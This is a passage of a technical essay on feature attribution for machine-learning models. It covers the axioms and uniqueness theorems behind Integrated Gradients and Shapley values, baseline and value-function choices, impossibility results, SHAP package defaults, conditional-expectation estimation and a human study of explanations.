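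Which requirement to give up depends partly on whether "impossible" inputs will stay impossible. The models f and g are the two lenders in the town where all the high earners are men. Lender A looks only at income and Lender B only at gender. They agree on the training data, so training could have produced either one, as with the networks in Sundararajan and colleagues' argument. But those networks implement one function and can never give different answers, whereas if a woman with a high income applies, Lender A will approve her and Lender B will reject her.

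## What the axioms leave open

Sensitivity(b), completeness and invariance on the data conflict, so no method can have every property one might want. Other theorems aim to show that exactly one method satisfies a given list of axioms. People often cite these uniqueness theorems as the reason for choosing a method. Several come from economics, where they concern ways of sharing a cost, and they needed repairs before they worked for machine-learning models.

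### What the uniqueness theorems prove

A path method moves from the baseline to the input along some route. At each step, it credits each feature with the small change in that feature times the slope of the output with respect to it. Integrated Gradients is the path method that takes a straight line. Single-baseline Shapley values, which Sundararajan and Najmi call Baseline Shapley, average n! path methods, one for each order in which the features can switch from baseline to actual values.

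Sundararajan and colleagues claimed in 2017 that only path methods satisfy sensitivity(b), linearity, completeness and implementation invariance. They relied on Eric Friedman's 2004 theorem about cost sharing, where extra demand never lowers the total cost and nobody pays a negative share. A model's output can fall as a feature rises, so attributions must sometimes be negative. Lundstrom and colleagues show that this difference makes the claim false, at least if the paths may only move forward, as they do in Friedman's theorem.

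For example, let f = x₁x₂, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), and suppose a path raises x₂ to 2, then raises x₁ to 1, then lowers x₂ to 1. The first step adds nothing to f because x₁ is still 0, the second adds 2, and the third subtracts 1, so the attributions are 2 for x₁ and −1 for x₂. A method that uses such paths satisfies all four axioms. But no mixture of forward-moving paths could give x₂ a negative attribution here, because f never falls as either feature rises.

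Lundstrom and colleagues repair the theorem with an extra axiom, non-decreasing positivity. If moving the features from baseline to input never lowers the output at any step, no feature may get a negative attribution. For smooth models, the methods that satisfy completeness, linearity, sensitivity(b) and this axiom are exactly the averages of forward-moving path methods. The result extends to many networks with ReLUs. It still allows infinitely many methods, so singling one out takes further axioms:

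- Symmetry: if swapping two features never changes the model's output, and the two have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal attributions.
- Affine scale invariance: changing a feature's units, for example from Fahrenheit to Celsius, does not change the attributions.
- Proportionality: if the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is all zeros, the attributions are proportional to the features' values.
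- Demand monotonicity, which conditional attributions can break: if the output never falls as a feature rises, neither does the feature's attribution.

| Method | Axioms that single it out |
|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, among methods that use one forward-moving path | Symmetry and affine scale invariance |
| Integrated Gradients, among all baseline methods | Completeness, linearity, affine scale invariance, non-decreasing positivity and proportionality |
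| Baseline Shapley, among all baseline methods | Completeness, linearity, sensitivity(b), affine scale invariance, non-decreasing positivity, symmetry and demand monotonicity |

The first row also corrects the 2017 paper's claim that symmetry was enough. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* credits the counterexamples to Lerma and Lucas. Their paths are straight when two features have the same start and end values, the only case symmetry covers, and bend otherwise. Affine scale invariance rules out these paths because it requires every path to be a stretched copy of the same shape. Baseline Shapley also satisfies both axioms, so they single out Integrated Gradients only among methods that use a single path. The argument for using a single path is that it is quick to compute, which is unrelated to how well it divides credit.

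Sundararajan and Najmi stated the other two results in 2020 without non-decreasing positivity. In their proof, they write the model as the difference between two functions that never decrease, then apply the economists' theorems to each. Lundstrom and colleagues object that a linear method might give negative shares even for those two functions, and the economists' theorems do not cover such methods. Adding non-decreasing positivity rules out these methods, which closes the gap in the proof.

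SHAP's uniqueness claim also had a gap. Lundberg and Lee stated that symmetry was redundant given their other axioms, but Sundararajan and Najmi give a counterexample. They consider the product x₁x₂x₃ when every feature equals 1, a value each feature very rarely takes. A method that always adds the features in the order 1, 2, 3 satisfies the other axioms but gives nearly all the credit to x₃, while the Shapley value gives each feature a third.

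### Integrated Gradients against Baseline Shapley

Integrated Gradients and Baseline Shapley give different attributions for f = (x₁ + x₂)³ with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (5, 1). The output rises from 0 to 216. Integrated Gradients divides this increase in the ratio 5 to 1, as proportionality requires, so x₁ receives 180. Baseline Shapley averages the effect of raising x₁ over the two orders in which the inputs can be raised. Raising x₁ first adds 125 and raising it second adds 216 − 1 = 215, so x₁ receives 170.

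| | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 180 | 36 |
| Baseline Shapley | 170 | 46 |

Sundararajan and Najmi find the first row "a bit more principled". That seems right if the features are amounts of the same thing, such as money in two accounts, because a dollar then gets the same credit whichever account holds it. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations* concedes that proportionality makes more sense for sharing costs than for explaining models, whose inputs are usually of different kinds.

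Baseline Shapley breaks proportionality in this example, and Integrated Gradients breaks demand monotonicity in another. Take f = min(x₁, x₂) with a baseline of (0, 0), and fix x₁ at 1. If x₂ is 0.9, it is the smaller input all along the straight line from the baseline, so Integrated Gradients attributes the whole output of 0.9 to it. If x₂ rises to 1.1, x₁ is the smaller input and x₂ gets nothing, although raising x₂ never lowers the minimum. Baseline Shapley gives x₂ half the output in both cases, so its attribution rises from 0.45 to 0.5. If x₁ and x₂ are equal, Integrated Gradients is undefined, because the partial derivatives don't exist anywhere on the line.

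The methods also differ on products of powers. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations* considers the function x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ with a baseline of zeros and both inputs equal to 2. Integrated Gradients attributes 100 times as much of the output to x₁ as to x₂, matching the ratio of their powers, while Baseline Shapley splits the output equally. The paper calls the equal split naive, but it is reasonable on the ground that setting either input to zero makes the whole product zero.

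Under these theorems, choosing between the two methods means choosing between axioms, and few people have firm views about proportionality or demand monotonicity outside a specific application. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations* concludes that a single best method is unlikely to exist.

### The baseline and the value function

Sundararajan and Najmi mistakenly give Baseline Shapley attributions of 2.5 and −1.5 for the minimum of 5 and 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), the minimum is zero until both features are present, so each feature gets ½ by their own definition. They then interpret the incorrect numbers, describing x₁ as trying to increase the minimum and x₂ as trying to decrease it.

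The printed numbers are correct for a different value function, in which a missing feature is left out of the minimum. The minimum of 5 alone is 5 and the minimum of 1 alone is 1, so x₁ gets ½ (5 − 0) + ½ (1 − 1) = 2.5 and x₂ gets ½ (1 − 0) + ½ (1 − 5) = −1.5. Both calculations apply Shapley's formula to the same function and input. Shapley's axioms give no reason to replace a missing number with zero rather than leave it out.

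The axioms for baseline methods do not determine the baseline either. They take x′ as given, so the lender's attributions satisfy them whichever applicant serves as the reference. Sundararajan and Najmi consider this freedom useful. If a rejected applicant wants to know what she could change, the lender can pick a baseline that matches her on fixed features such as age. Those features then get zero attribution, and the others share all the credit. This baseline would not suit an auditor asking whether the model uses age, because age gets zero either way.

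When no single baseline is a natural choice, the obvious alternative is to average over many, but that requires choosing a population. Suppose f = x + y, where x and y are independent and each is either 1 or 2. If x is 2 with probability p and y is 2 with probability q, then at the input (2, 2) x is credited with 1 − p and y with 1 − q. The function is symmetric in x and y and their values are equal, yet the feature with the rarer value gets more credit. The conditional and marginal rules agree here because the features are independent, so choosing between them doesn't change this result.

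Sundararajan and Najmi also prove that Baseline Shapley is a limiting case of conditional attribution for a made-up population. In one such population, each feature independently has its baseline value for almost everyone and the applicant's value for a tiny fraction. Knowing some of the applicant's features then doesn't help predict the others, which almost certainly have their baseline values. "Shapley values with conditional expectations" can therefore mean very different attributions, depending on the population.

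### Why the axioms push methods together

Taimeskhanov and Garreau derive their result about nearly linear models by splitting a smooth model into a linear part and a remainder. For any point x₀,

f(x) = f(x₀) + Σ_j b_j (x_j − x₀_j) + R(x)

where b_j is the slope for feature j at x₀. Linearity lets a method attribute the pieces separately. The constant gets zero. Each term in the sum uses one feature, so completeness and sensitivity(b) give that feature b_j times its distance from the baseline. Every method that satisfies the three axioms must therefore agree on gradient times distance and can differ only on R.

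If all d features lie between 0 and 1, R is no larger than dM/2, where M measures the greatest curvature of f. Taimeskhanov and Garreau conclude that the attributions for R are at most LdM/2, where L limits how far attributions can move when the model's outputs change slightly. For a linear model, M is zero and all the methods give the same attributions.

The bound doesn't cover Integrated Gradients, because no such L exists for it. The function ε sin((x₁ − x₂)/ε) never exceeds ε in size, but its slopes in x₁ and x₂ are 1 and −1 all along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so Integrated Gradients gives 1 and −1 however small ε is. The conclusion still holds for Integrated Gradients, but for a different reason, which is that the slopes it averages barely vary when the model is nearly linear. Baseline Shapley meets the condition because it only adds and subtracts outputs at a fixed number of points.

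Taimeskhanov and Garreau worry that faults of gradient times input, such as a tendency to pick out edges in photographs, may carry over to every method that satisfies the axioms. The argument is weak for strongly curved models. On the capped income function, for example, gradient times distance gives 0 and Integrated Gradients gives 1.

Their alternative keeps linearity and drops the other two axioms. It starts with the simplest models, which output 1 inside a box and 0 outside. With two features, suppose the box covers a to b for the first feature and c to e for the second. If x₁ lies between a and b, the first feature gets e − c, the length of the other side. The idea is that when the box covers nearly the whole range of the second feature, falling inside it depends mostly on the first. Any continuous model is approximately a sum of such boxes, each multiplied by a number. Adding up their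 attributions gives, in the limit,

φ₁ = ∫₀¹ f(x₁, y) dy

This is the partial dependence curve at x₁, with all values of the second feature weighted equally. Other choices for the boxes reproduce other existing methods.

The drawback is easy to see with f = x₂, where the unused first feature gets ½, the average of x₂, for every input. If a model always outputs 5, each feature gets 5. These attributions can be read as average outputs with one feature held fixed, but not as shares of a prediction. Taimeskhanov and Garreau have made the starting assumptions easier to inspect, but how to attribute a box is still a choice.

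### When attributions do no better than guessing

Completeness fixes the total change between baseline and input, and this says little about what the model does near the input. Suppose income contributes to a score through one of three curves, with a baseline of 0 and an applicant at 2:

| Contribution of income x | Attribution at x = 2 | Effect of slightly more income |
|---|---|---|
| x/2 | 1 | Raises the score |
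| x up to 1, then constant | 1 | None |
| x up to 1.5, then falling at the same rate | 1 | Lowers the score |

Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and Kim (2024) turn this observation into a general theorem in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. They treat reading an attribution as a test in which someone uses the numbers to answer a yes-or-no question about the model, such as whether more income would raise the score. With complete and linear methods, which include Integrated Gradients and SHAP, that person can do no better than random guessing.

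Here, "no better than guessing" means that a rule's probabilities of being right on the first and third curves add up to 1, as they would for a coin flip that ignored the attribution. The two curves produce the same attribution, so any rule that uses only the attribution must return "raises" with the same probability p on both. It is then right with probability p on the first curve and 1 − p on the third. The theorem concerns the worst case on each side, so one such pair of models is enough.

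The result depends on three conditions. The class of possible models must be rich enough to include curves that bend near the input without changing the total. Neural networks easily meet this condition. The question must concern behaviour that the total does not determine, such as the local slope. The reader must also know nothing else about the model. If the reader knows that the model is linear, for example, a positive marginal attribution for an above-average income shows that more income raises the score.

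The theorem is therefore compatible with the earlier finding that a nonzero marginal attribution proves that the model uses a feature somewhere. It doesn't show that models with misleading attributions are common in practice. Completeness and linearity are compatible, since Integrated Gradients satisfies both, so *The Attribution Impossibility* is wrong to summarize the theorem as showing that they conflict.

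Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question first and then testing it directly. For example, someone who wants to know whether more income would help can raise the income on the form by several small amounts and run the model each time. They report that such repeated evaluations can outperform more complicated attribution methods. But people often want an explanation before they have a precise question. An attribution may still be useful for suggesting one, provided that somebody then runs the test.

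### A feature that only removes noise

Even a feature that the model uses and needs may contain no information about the outcome by itself. Suppose a quarry company wants to predict a truck's load, z. A weighbridge records the weight of the loaded truck, x₁ = z + d, where d is the truck's empty weight. The company's files supply x₂ = d. The model f = x₁ − x₂ always predicts the load exactly.

If heavy and light trucks carry the same loads on average, the empty weight is unrelated to the target and helps predict it only by cancelling the part of x₁ that doesn't depend on the load. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable.

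We measure each quantity as its difference from its average and assume that z and d are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. For a truck with z = 1 and d = 2, the inputs are (3, 2) and the output is 1. If we know only x₁, we expect half of it to be load, so the conditional v({1}) is 1.5. Knowing only x₂ doesn't change our estimate of the load, so v({2}) is 0.

| | Loaded weight x₁ | Empty weight x₂ |
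|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 3 | −2 |
| Conditional | 1.25 | −0.25 |

Both rules credit x₂. The marginal attribution is x₂'s coefficient times its value. The conditional attribution comes entirely from the ordering that starts with x₁, where learning that the truck is heavy lowers the expected load from 1.5 to 1. So we can't tell from either attribution whether a feature is associated with the target, although the conditional rule is supposed to reflect the data.

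Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014) drew attention to this problem for brain imaging in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. A sensor that picks up only background noise can get a large weight because it helps remove noise from another sensor's signal. A researcher who reads the weights as a map of brain activity would then place the activity in the wrong spot. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) derived how many explanation methods behave on a two-feature problem of this kind and found that most give the suppressor nonzero importance.

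The credit correctly describes the model, which always subtracts x₂, but a reader would be wrong to conclude from it that trucks with a low empty weight carry more. Haufe and colleagues recommend reporting each feature's covariance with a linear model's output. For the trucks, that covariance is 1 for the loaded weight and 0 for the empty weight.

The covariances have the opposite weakness. They give zero to the empty weight, x₂, but a manager who deleted it for that reason could do no better than predict x₁/2, which leaves half the variation in loads unexplained. Asymmetric Shapley values with x₂ placed first also give x₂ zero, and they give x₁ the whole output of 1. That order is defensible here because a truck's empty weight helps determine its loaded weight.

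### Features that guarantee the prediction

A group of logicians and computer scientists around Joao Marques-Silva makes a more radical criticism, which applies even when features are independent and the conditional and marginal rules agree. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2025), in *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores*, use a model with two binary features and four equally likely inputs:

| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
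|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −½ |
| 0 | 1 | 1½ |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

For the input (1, 1), x₁ = 1 guarantees an output of 1, whatever x₂ is. But the Shapley values are 0 for x₁ and ¼ for x₂. The average output is ¾, and learning x₁ first raises the expected output by ¼, to 1. If we already know that x₂ is 1, the expected output is 1¼, and learning x₁ lowers it by ¼, to 1. The Shapley value of x₁ is the average of these two changes, so it is 0.

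The problem also occurs with other outputs and other kinds of model. In *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) replace the four outputs with 1 − 6α, 1 + 2α, 1 and 1. The scores are then 0 and α, so the misplaced credit can be arbitrarily large. They also construct continuous and smooth models with the same defect, and prove that for every number of binary features from four upwards, there is a yes-or-no classifier whose largest score goes to a feature they consider irrelevant.

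A feature is "irrelevant" here if it belongs to no abductive explanation. An abductive explanation is a set of features whose values guarantee the prediction, where dropping any one feature would lose the guarantee. *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Marques-Silva, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that outputs 1 if any of four binary features is 1. For the input (0, 0, 0, 1), only the fourth feature is relevant, and Marques-Silva calls the other three "absolutely unimportant".

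The Shapley values for this input, with all 16 inputs equally likely, are about 0.23 for the fourth feature and −0.06 for each of the others. The negative values are reasonable as measures of how learning a feature changes the expected output. Each zero removes one way the output might have been 1, so learning it lowers the expected output until we know the fourth feature. The model uses all four features, so sensitivity(b) does not require any of them to get zero. The counterexamples show that Shapley values based on averages do not identify which features guarantee a prediction. To call the scores wrong, we must also assume that an explanation should identify those features.

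Létoffé and colleagues keep Shapley's formula but change the value function, so that v(S) is 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise. For the table above, x₁ then gets 1 and x₂ gets 0. They prove that a feature's score under this value function is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant. They also criticize Baseline Shapley, using a similar example with scores of 0 and 1.

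For a model with numerical outputs, someone must set a threshold for how large a difference counts as a change in the prediction. Take the lender's applicant with high income and high spending, who scores 60. If differences of up to 10 points don't count, it takes both features to guarantee the score, so each gets ½. If differences of up to 20 points don't count, income alone guarantees the score, so it gets 1 and spending gets 0. The attributions always add up to 1, so they no longer divide the 20 points, and they can't show that high spending lowers the score. The example from Létoffé and colleagues also depends on the threshold. They set it at 0.5, so 1½ counts as the same prediction as 1. Either feature then guarantees the prediction, and both are relevant.

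Létoffé and colleagues prove that computing the corrected scores is NP-hard even for some kinds of circuit whose ordinary Shapley values are quick to compute, and *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that nobody has found a fast algorithm. The program nuSHAP therefore offers a version that checks the guarantee only against a sample of inputs, which can be the training data. *The Explanation Game* (2025) compared nuSHAP's scores with SHAP's on 50 cases from each of several datasets and found essentially no correlation. This confirms that the two programs measure different things but doesn't show which is more useful.

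Using the training data also brings back the choice of whether to respect correlations. Suppose f = x₁ and the two features are always equal in the data. Every sampled case with x₂ = 1 has an output of 1, so x₂ appears to guarantee the prediction and gets a score of ½, although the model never uses it. If the sample includes all four combinations of values, x₂ gets zero. Rare values also cause trouble, as they do for exact matching. If no two people in the sample share a value for any feature, each feature alone appears to guarantee the prediction, and all features get equal scores.

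### Rankings that must hold for every model

*The Attribution Impossibility* (May 2026) proves that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof concerns overall importance across a set of models trained on the same data. A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts the feature with the larger attribution first, and complete if it ranks every pair of features. This sense of "complete" is unrelated to whether attributions add up.

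The proof is short. Suppose training can produce one model that relies more on income and another that relies more on a correlated feature, such as debt. A complete ranking must put one of these features first, and if it is also stable, it must put the same one first for both models, which makes it unfaithful to one of them.

This is almost immediate, so the important question is whether training produces both models. The paper argues that it usually does when features are interchangeable in the data and the training procedure involves chance. It found unstable rankings in 68% of the 77 public datasets it surveyed. The conflict would not arise if training always gave the same model or had a built-in bias toward one feature.

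The size of the problem depends on the type of model. Lasso tends to drop one feature of a correlated pair, which makes the ratio between their importance scores infinite. Random forests use the two features more evenly as the number of trees grows. For boosted trees, which are trained one after another on the remaining errors, the paper derives a ratio of 1/(1 − r²) for features with correlation r. This is only a rough guide. At r = 0.9 the formula gives 5.3, but in the paper's simulations the trees used one feature about 2 times as often as the other when they had a single split, and 1.3 times as often when they were three levels deep.

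The paper's remedy is to combine at least 25 models and drop the requirement to rank every pair of features. Two features are treated as tied if the gap between their average attributions is small compared with the variation between models.

Conditional attributions narrow the gap between correlated features but don't close it. Suppose one model outputs x₁ and another outputs x₂, where the two features are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.9. The marginal rule gives all the importance to the feature the model uses. Under the conditional rule, that feature's attributions are on average only 1.4 times as large as the other's. The features' ranking still reverses from one model to the other, and they tie only if they are perfectly correlated.

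## What explanation software returns and how people read it

Anyone who runs an explanation package with its default settings uses the package's value function, whether or not they know which one. That function may differ from the one defined in the paper that introduced the method.

### SHAP's definition and its computation

This happened with SHAP, the best-known method, which Lundberg and Lee define with the conditional rule but compute with the marginal one. They also offer a further shortcut for linear models:

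v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

≈ E[f(x_S, X_rest)], assuming independent features

≈ f(x_S, E[X_rest]), assuming a linear model as well

The last line replaces the average of many outputs with the output for one averaged input, which amounts to using a single baseline. If we know only that the lender's applicant has a high income, the definition gives 64 and both approximations give 70.

As a marginal attribution, 70 is exactly right, but it can be an error if it is meant to estimate a conditional one. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) treats the independence assumption as a way of estimating conditional attributions that is biased when features are dependent.

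The Python package SHAP still mixes the two views. According to the documentation of its tree explainer, SHAP values "rely on conditional expectations". The same page cites Janzing and colleagues, who argued against conditional expectations, as the basis for one of the explainer's two calculation methods.

### What the packages return by default

SHAP's kernel explainer works with any model. It fills in missing features with values from a background dataset that the user supplies, so it returns marginal attributions. If the background is a single row of zeros, the result is a single-baseline attribution.

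Since version 0.47, SHAP's kernel explainer also gives nonzero attributions to at most ten features by default. In a model with 50 inputs, at least 40 therefore get zero, even if the model uses them. The attributions still have to add up to the same total, so those of the remaining features change to make up the difference.

Since version 0.47, the tree explainer has by default returned marginal attributions if the user supplies background data and used the path-dependent method otherwise. The results of the path-dependent method can depend on how the splits in a tree are arranged. The shapiq package also uses this method for trees unless the user chooses a different mode.

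For linear models, SHAP multiplies each coefficient by the feature's value minus its mean, which gives the marginal attribution. An optional setting gives conditional attributions instead, and SHAP's *Math behind LinearExplainer with correlation feature perturbation* explains that this calculation assumes the features are normally distributed. SHAP's developers have deprecated the setting in favour of separate tools for filling in missing features.

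The R package shapr implements the methods of Aas and colleagues. Janzing and colleagues used it to calculate the conditional attributions in their experiments.

For the applicant with high income and high spending, these methods give the following results, if the lender's tree asks about income first:

| Software and settings | Income | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP kernel explainer, with the ten files as background | +30 | −10 |
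| SHAP linear explainer, default setting | +30 | −10 |
| SHAP linear explainer, correlation setting | +18 | +2 |
| SHAP tree explainer, with the ten files as background | +30 | −10 |
| SHAP tree explainer, without background data | +27 | −7 |
| shapr, if its estimates are exact | +18 | +2 |

The units can also vary. By default, the tree explainer explains a model's raw output, which is a probability for a random forest from the scikit-learn library but log odds for a binary classifier from XGBoost, a program for boosted trees. An attribution of +1 in log odds has no fixed equivalent in percentage points, because adding 1 to the log odds raises a probability of 50% to 73% but a probability of 95% only to 98%.

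### Why conditional attributions are hard to estimate

A conditional attribution requires an average output for each possible set of known features, taken over the people who match the applicant on that set. Real data often contain too few matches. Chen and colleagues give the example of someone who is 5.879 feet tall, a height that perhaps nobody else in the data shares.

If nobody else shares any of the applicant's values, exact matching gives every feature equal credit, as explained earlier. The size of each share follows from Shapley's formula. Since v(S) is f(x) for every set except the empty one, only the term for the empty set is left, with weight 0!(n − 1)!/n! = 1/n, so

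φ_i = (f(x) − E[f(X)]) / n

If the lender recorded exact incomes and spending, income and spending would each get 10 of the applicant's 20 points. If it also recorded eight irrelevant features just as precisely, each of the ten features would get 2 points.

Sundararajan and Najmi found that adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data gave all ten features identical attributions, although the model used only three.

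One remedy is to accept approximate matches, such as anyone within 0.025 feet of the person's height, but this requires choosing a tolerance. Sundararajan and Najmi tried tolerances of 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations, which gave different attributions, and found no clear way to choose between them. Nearest-neighbour methods that give more weight to similar cases also require deciding how close is close enough. When many features are known, there may be no similar cases.

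Analysts can also assume that the data follow a normal distribution. They estimate the means and covariances once, and a formula then gives the distribution of the unknown features for any set of known ones. This method is fast, but its estimates can be badly biased if the assumption is wrong.

For a high earner in the lender's files, the formula gives spending a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4. The mean is correct, because four of the five high earners have a spending value of 1 and the other has 0. The lender's linear model therefore gives the correct average score of 64. But the formula also allows spending values such as 0.4 and 1.2, which no application contains, and a more flexible model might give strange scores for them.

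### Tests of learned estimates

Machine-learning models can estimate conditional expectations without assuming a particular distribution. In February 2026, Olsen and Christensen compared many such methods with TabPFN, a pretrained network for tabular data.

Olsen and Christensen began with simulations in which they knew the true conditional attributions. With eight normally distributed features, the methods that assumed a normal or similar distribution did best. Those methods did notably worse when Olsen and Christensen changed the data to a different distribution.

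With real data, the true attributions are unknown, so Olsen and Christensen measured the average squared difference between the model's output f(x) and the estimated v(S), over many cases and sets of features. Even a perfect estimate has some error on this measure, because the known features don't fully determine the output. This unavoidable error is the same for every method, so differences between methods reflect how well they estimate the conditional expectation.

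| Data | Marginal rule | Normal distribution | TabPFN | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone, numerical features | 8.68 | 1.35 | 1.14 | 1.17 |
| Abalone, all features | 9.14 | not tested | 1.14 | 1.18 |
| Diabetes | 0.196 | 0.127 | 0.125 | 0.126 |
| Wine quality | 0.145 | 0.118 | 0.129 | 0.071 |
| Census incomes | 0.041 | not tested | 0.029 | 0.026 |

The TabPFN column gives the results for the best version of TabPFN. The test measures only how well each method approximates the conditional rule, so the large errors in the marginal column do not mean that the marginal attributions were wrong.

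TabPFN did best on the first three datasets, where the models being explained were smooth. The wine and census models were made of decision trees, and tree-based estimators did better than TabPFN there. Olsen and Christensen call TabPFN "only marginally worse" in such cases. That seems fair for the census data but not for the wine data, where TabPFN closed less than a quarter of the gap between the marginal rule and the best method.

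TabPFN was much faster than its main competitors. On the abalone data with all features, it took about 4 minutes, compared with 12 hours for the previous best method, although it ran on a graphics processor and the older method did not. On the census data, which have 14 features and 16,384 possible feature sets, TabPFN took about three days and the tree-based alternative took 35. A simpler version of TabPFN took 11 hours and had nearly the same error.

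These times are for running TabPFN separately on each set of features. TabPFN accepts missing values, so one can instead run it once on the full table and leave the unknown columns blank. This is simpler, but it was among the least accurate methods in the comparison, probably because TabPFN's training tables seldom had entire columns missing.

### How much the choice changes a ranking

A lender that tells applicants only which features mattered most might not care about the exact attribution values, as long as the order of the features stays the same. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, August 2026) tests how much that order changes when a nearest-neighbour version of conditional sampling replaces marginal sampling.

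Oh explained 20 predictions from a random forest on each of six datasets. To measure a feature's importance, Oh replaced its value, left the other features alone, and averaged the change in output. The marginal version took replacement values from the whole training set. The conditional version took them from the 20, 50 or 200 nearest cases, judged by the two features most correlated with the one whose value was replaced.

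The table shows how well the two rankings agreed. Kendall's tau is the share of feature pairs that are in the same order in both rankings, minus the share that are in opposite orders. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.5 means that 75% of the pairs are in the same order, and 0.8 means that 90% are.

| Data | Kendall's tau | Overlap of the top three features |
|---|---|---|
| California house prices | 0.47–0.58 | 0.62–0.63 |
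| Wine quality | 0.53–0.60 | 0.77–0.80 |
| Census incomes | 0.55–0.65 | 0.65–0.72 |
| Bicycle rentals | 0.61–0.70 | 0.50–0.67 |
| Diabetes | 0.68–0.76 | 0.70–0.75 |
| Medical insurance charges | 0.80–0.82 | About 0.9 |

For comparison, Oh measured the agreement between SHAP and LIME, which fits a simple linear model near the input, and found a tau of 0.50 for wine and 0.70 for insurance. Changing how one samples replacement values can therefore alter a ranking almost as much as switching explanation methods.

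These figures are only a rough guide to Shapley values. Oh's measure gives an unused feature zero under either kind of sampling, whereas conditional Shapley values can give it credit, so Shapley rankings might differ more. But some of the disagreement may be noise from using only 20 or 50 neighbours. Agreement was highest with 200 neighbours on all six datasets, as expected, because a larger group of neighbours is more like the whole training set.

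### What analysts made of the explanations

In April 2026, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues reported an experiment that tested whether the choice of Shapley variant matters to people who use the explanations. The 37 participants included only five professional fraud analysts, though many of the others knew machine learning well. Together they reviewed 3,735 cases about health, credit, income and fraud.

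For each case, participants saw a model's risk score, usually with an explanation made up of a bar chart of the four largest attributions and short sentences such as "Age value of 70 is high". Cases without an explanation served as a comparison. The explanations came from one of eight Shapley variants, chosen at random, and participants did not know which. Participants decided whether the case was risky, then reported how confident they were and whether the explanation was clear or confusing.

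The table gives odds ratios for five of the variants. A clarity ratio above 1 means participants rated the variant clear more often than average. The confidence and accuracy ratios compare each variant with cases that had no explanation.

| Variant | Clarity | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint-marginal | 1.52 | 1.20 | 1.19 |
| Conditional | 1.23 | 1.58 | 0.99 |
| Marginal | 1.18 | 1.11 | 0.76 |
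| Single baseline of average values | 1.17 | 1.49 | 1.05 |
| Single baseline of zeros | 0.57 | 1.20 | 1.04 |

Participants found the joint-marginal variant, which draws each missing feature separately and so ignores all correlations, the clearest. If they rated an average explanation clear 60% of the time, an odds ratio of 1.52 would mean they rated this variant clear about 70% of the time.

But none of the variants had a statistically significant effect on the accuracy of participants' decisions, even when the explanations were clearer. The conditional variant made participants more confident but not more accurate, which Oliveira e Silva and colleagues describe as a risk of automation bias, or trusting a computer too readily.

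The experiment could have missed a moderate effect on accuracy, because the 95% confidence interval for the conditional variant's accuracy odds ratio runs from roughly 0.7 to 1.4. The claim in the paper's abstract that explanations "consistently increased decision confidence" is only partly supported, because the increase for the marginal variant was too small to distinguish from chance.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues suggest that people may find explanations easier to understand when they are true to the model. But the marginal variant is also true to the model, and participants rated it about as clear as the conditional one. Something more specific than being true to the model probably made the joint-marginal explanations clearer.

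The results for the conditional variant also depend on how the experimenters computed it. To produce explanations quickly, they trained neural networks to predict the attributions. The most important feature in the networks' output matched that of a slower reference calculation 80% of the time for the marginal variant but only 63% for the conditional one, so participants who saw conditional explanations were often looking at a poor approximation.

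Standard technical tests could not replace asking people. The zero baseline did best on a test that removes the highest-ranked features and measures how quickly the model becomes uncertain, but participants found this baseline the most confusing. Explanations that concentrated credit on a few features were associated with lower confidence, although designers often assume they are easier to use.

The experiment measured whether participants found the explanations clear, not whether they understood them. Someone can find a bar chart clear and still mistake a conditional attribution for a description of the model's formula.

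Someone can read a SHAP value correctly and still not know how the feature affects the prediction. Oh compared pairs of features with nearly equal SHAP values and found that in about half of the pairs, the two features affected the prediction in different ways. For example, alcohol had a SHAP value of 0.170 for one wine and 0.175 for another. For the first wine, alcohol had almost the same effect with or without the other features, but for the second, the other features strengthened alcohol's effect.

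### What a report should state

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) argue in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* that readers should not have to work out for themselves what an explanation means. They propose that whoever provides the explanation attach a card stating what readers can and cannot conclude from it.

The paper's main example is a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change that would reverse a decision. A bank rejects a 32-year-old woman with $4,000 in her account and tells her she would need $14,000. She plans to save $5,000 a year and reapply at 34. Her plan assumes that the advice will still hold when she is two years older, and that having more than $14,000 would not count against her. With a complicated model, either assumption could be false.

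A card would show where the advice holds. Günther and colleagues made one for a decision tree trained on German credit data. In their example, an applicant needs savings of 100 marks to get the loan. According to the card, the advice holds for any larger amount, as long as the applicant does not open a checking account, a condition few applicants would guess. Changes in other features, such as the applicant's job, could also alter the decision.

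For SHAP, Günther and colleagues propose showing several explanations to reveal how stable they are, along with information about whether the attributions are connected to the prediction. They add that this connection can be shown only if the features do not interact strongly. For some models, then, an accurate card would include a warning not to rely on the attributions.

Sarpong and Commey address researchers instead of applicants, and use a ten-item checklist to ask them to report the mathematical choices behind an attribution, including the value function and the reference input. Some of the other choices, such as the path for Integrated Gradients, apply only to particular methods.

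Applied to a Shapley attribution, these proposals suggest reporting at least the following:

- The output being explained and its units, such as log odds or probability.
- How the method filled in missing features, and for conditional attributions, how it estimated the conditional expectation.
- The baseline or background population. Comparing an older man with other older men answers a different question from comparing him with everyone.
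- The full list of features, because adding a redundant one can change conditional attributions.
- The software, its version and any settings that affect the result, including a limit on the number of features.
- How much the attributions change with a different background sample.
- A sentence saying what the number means.

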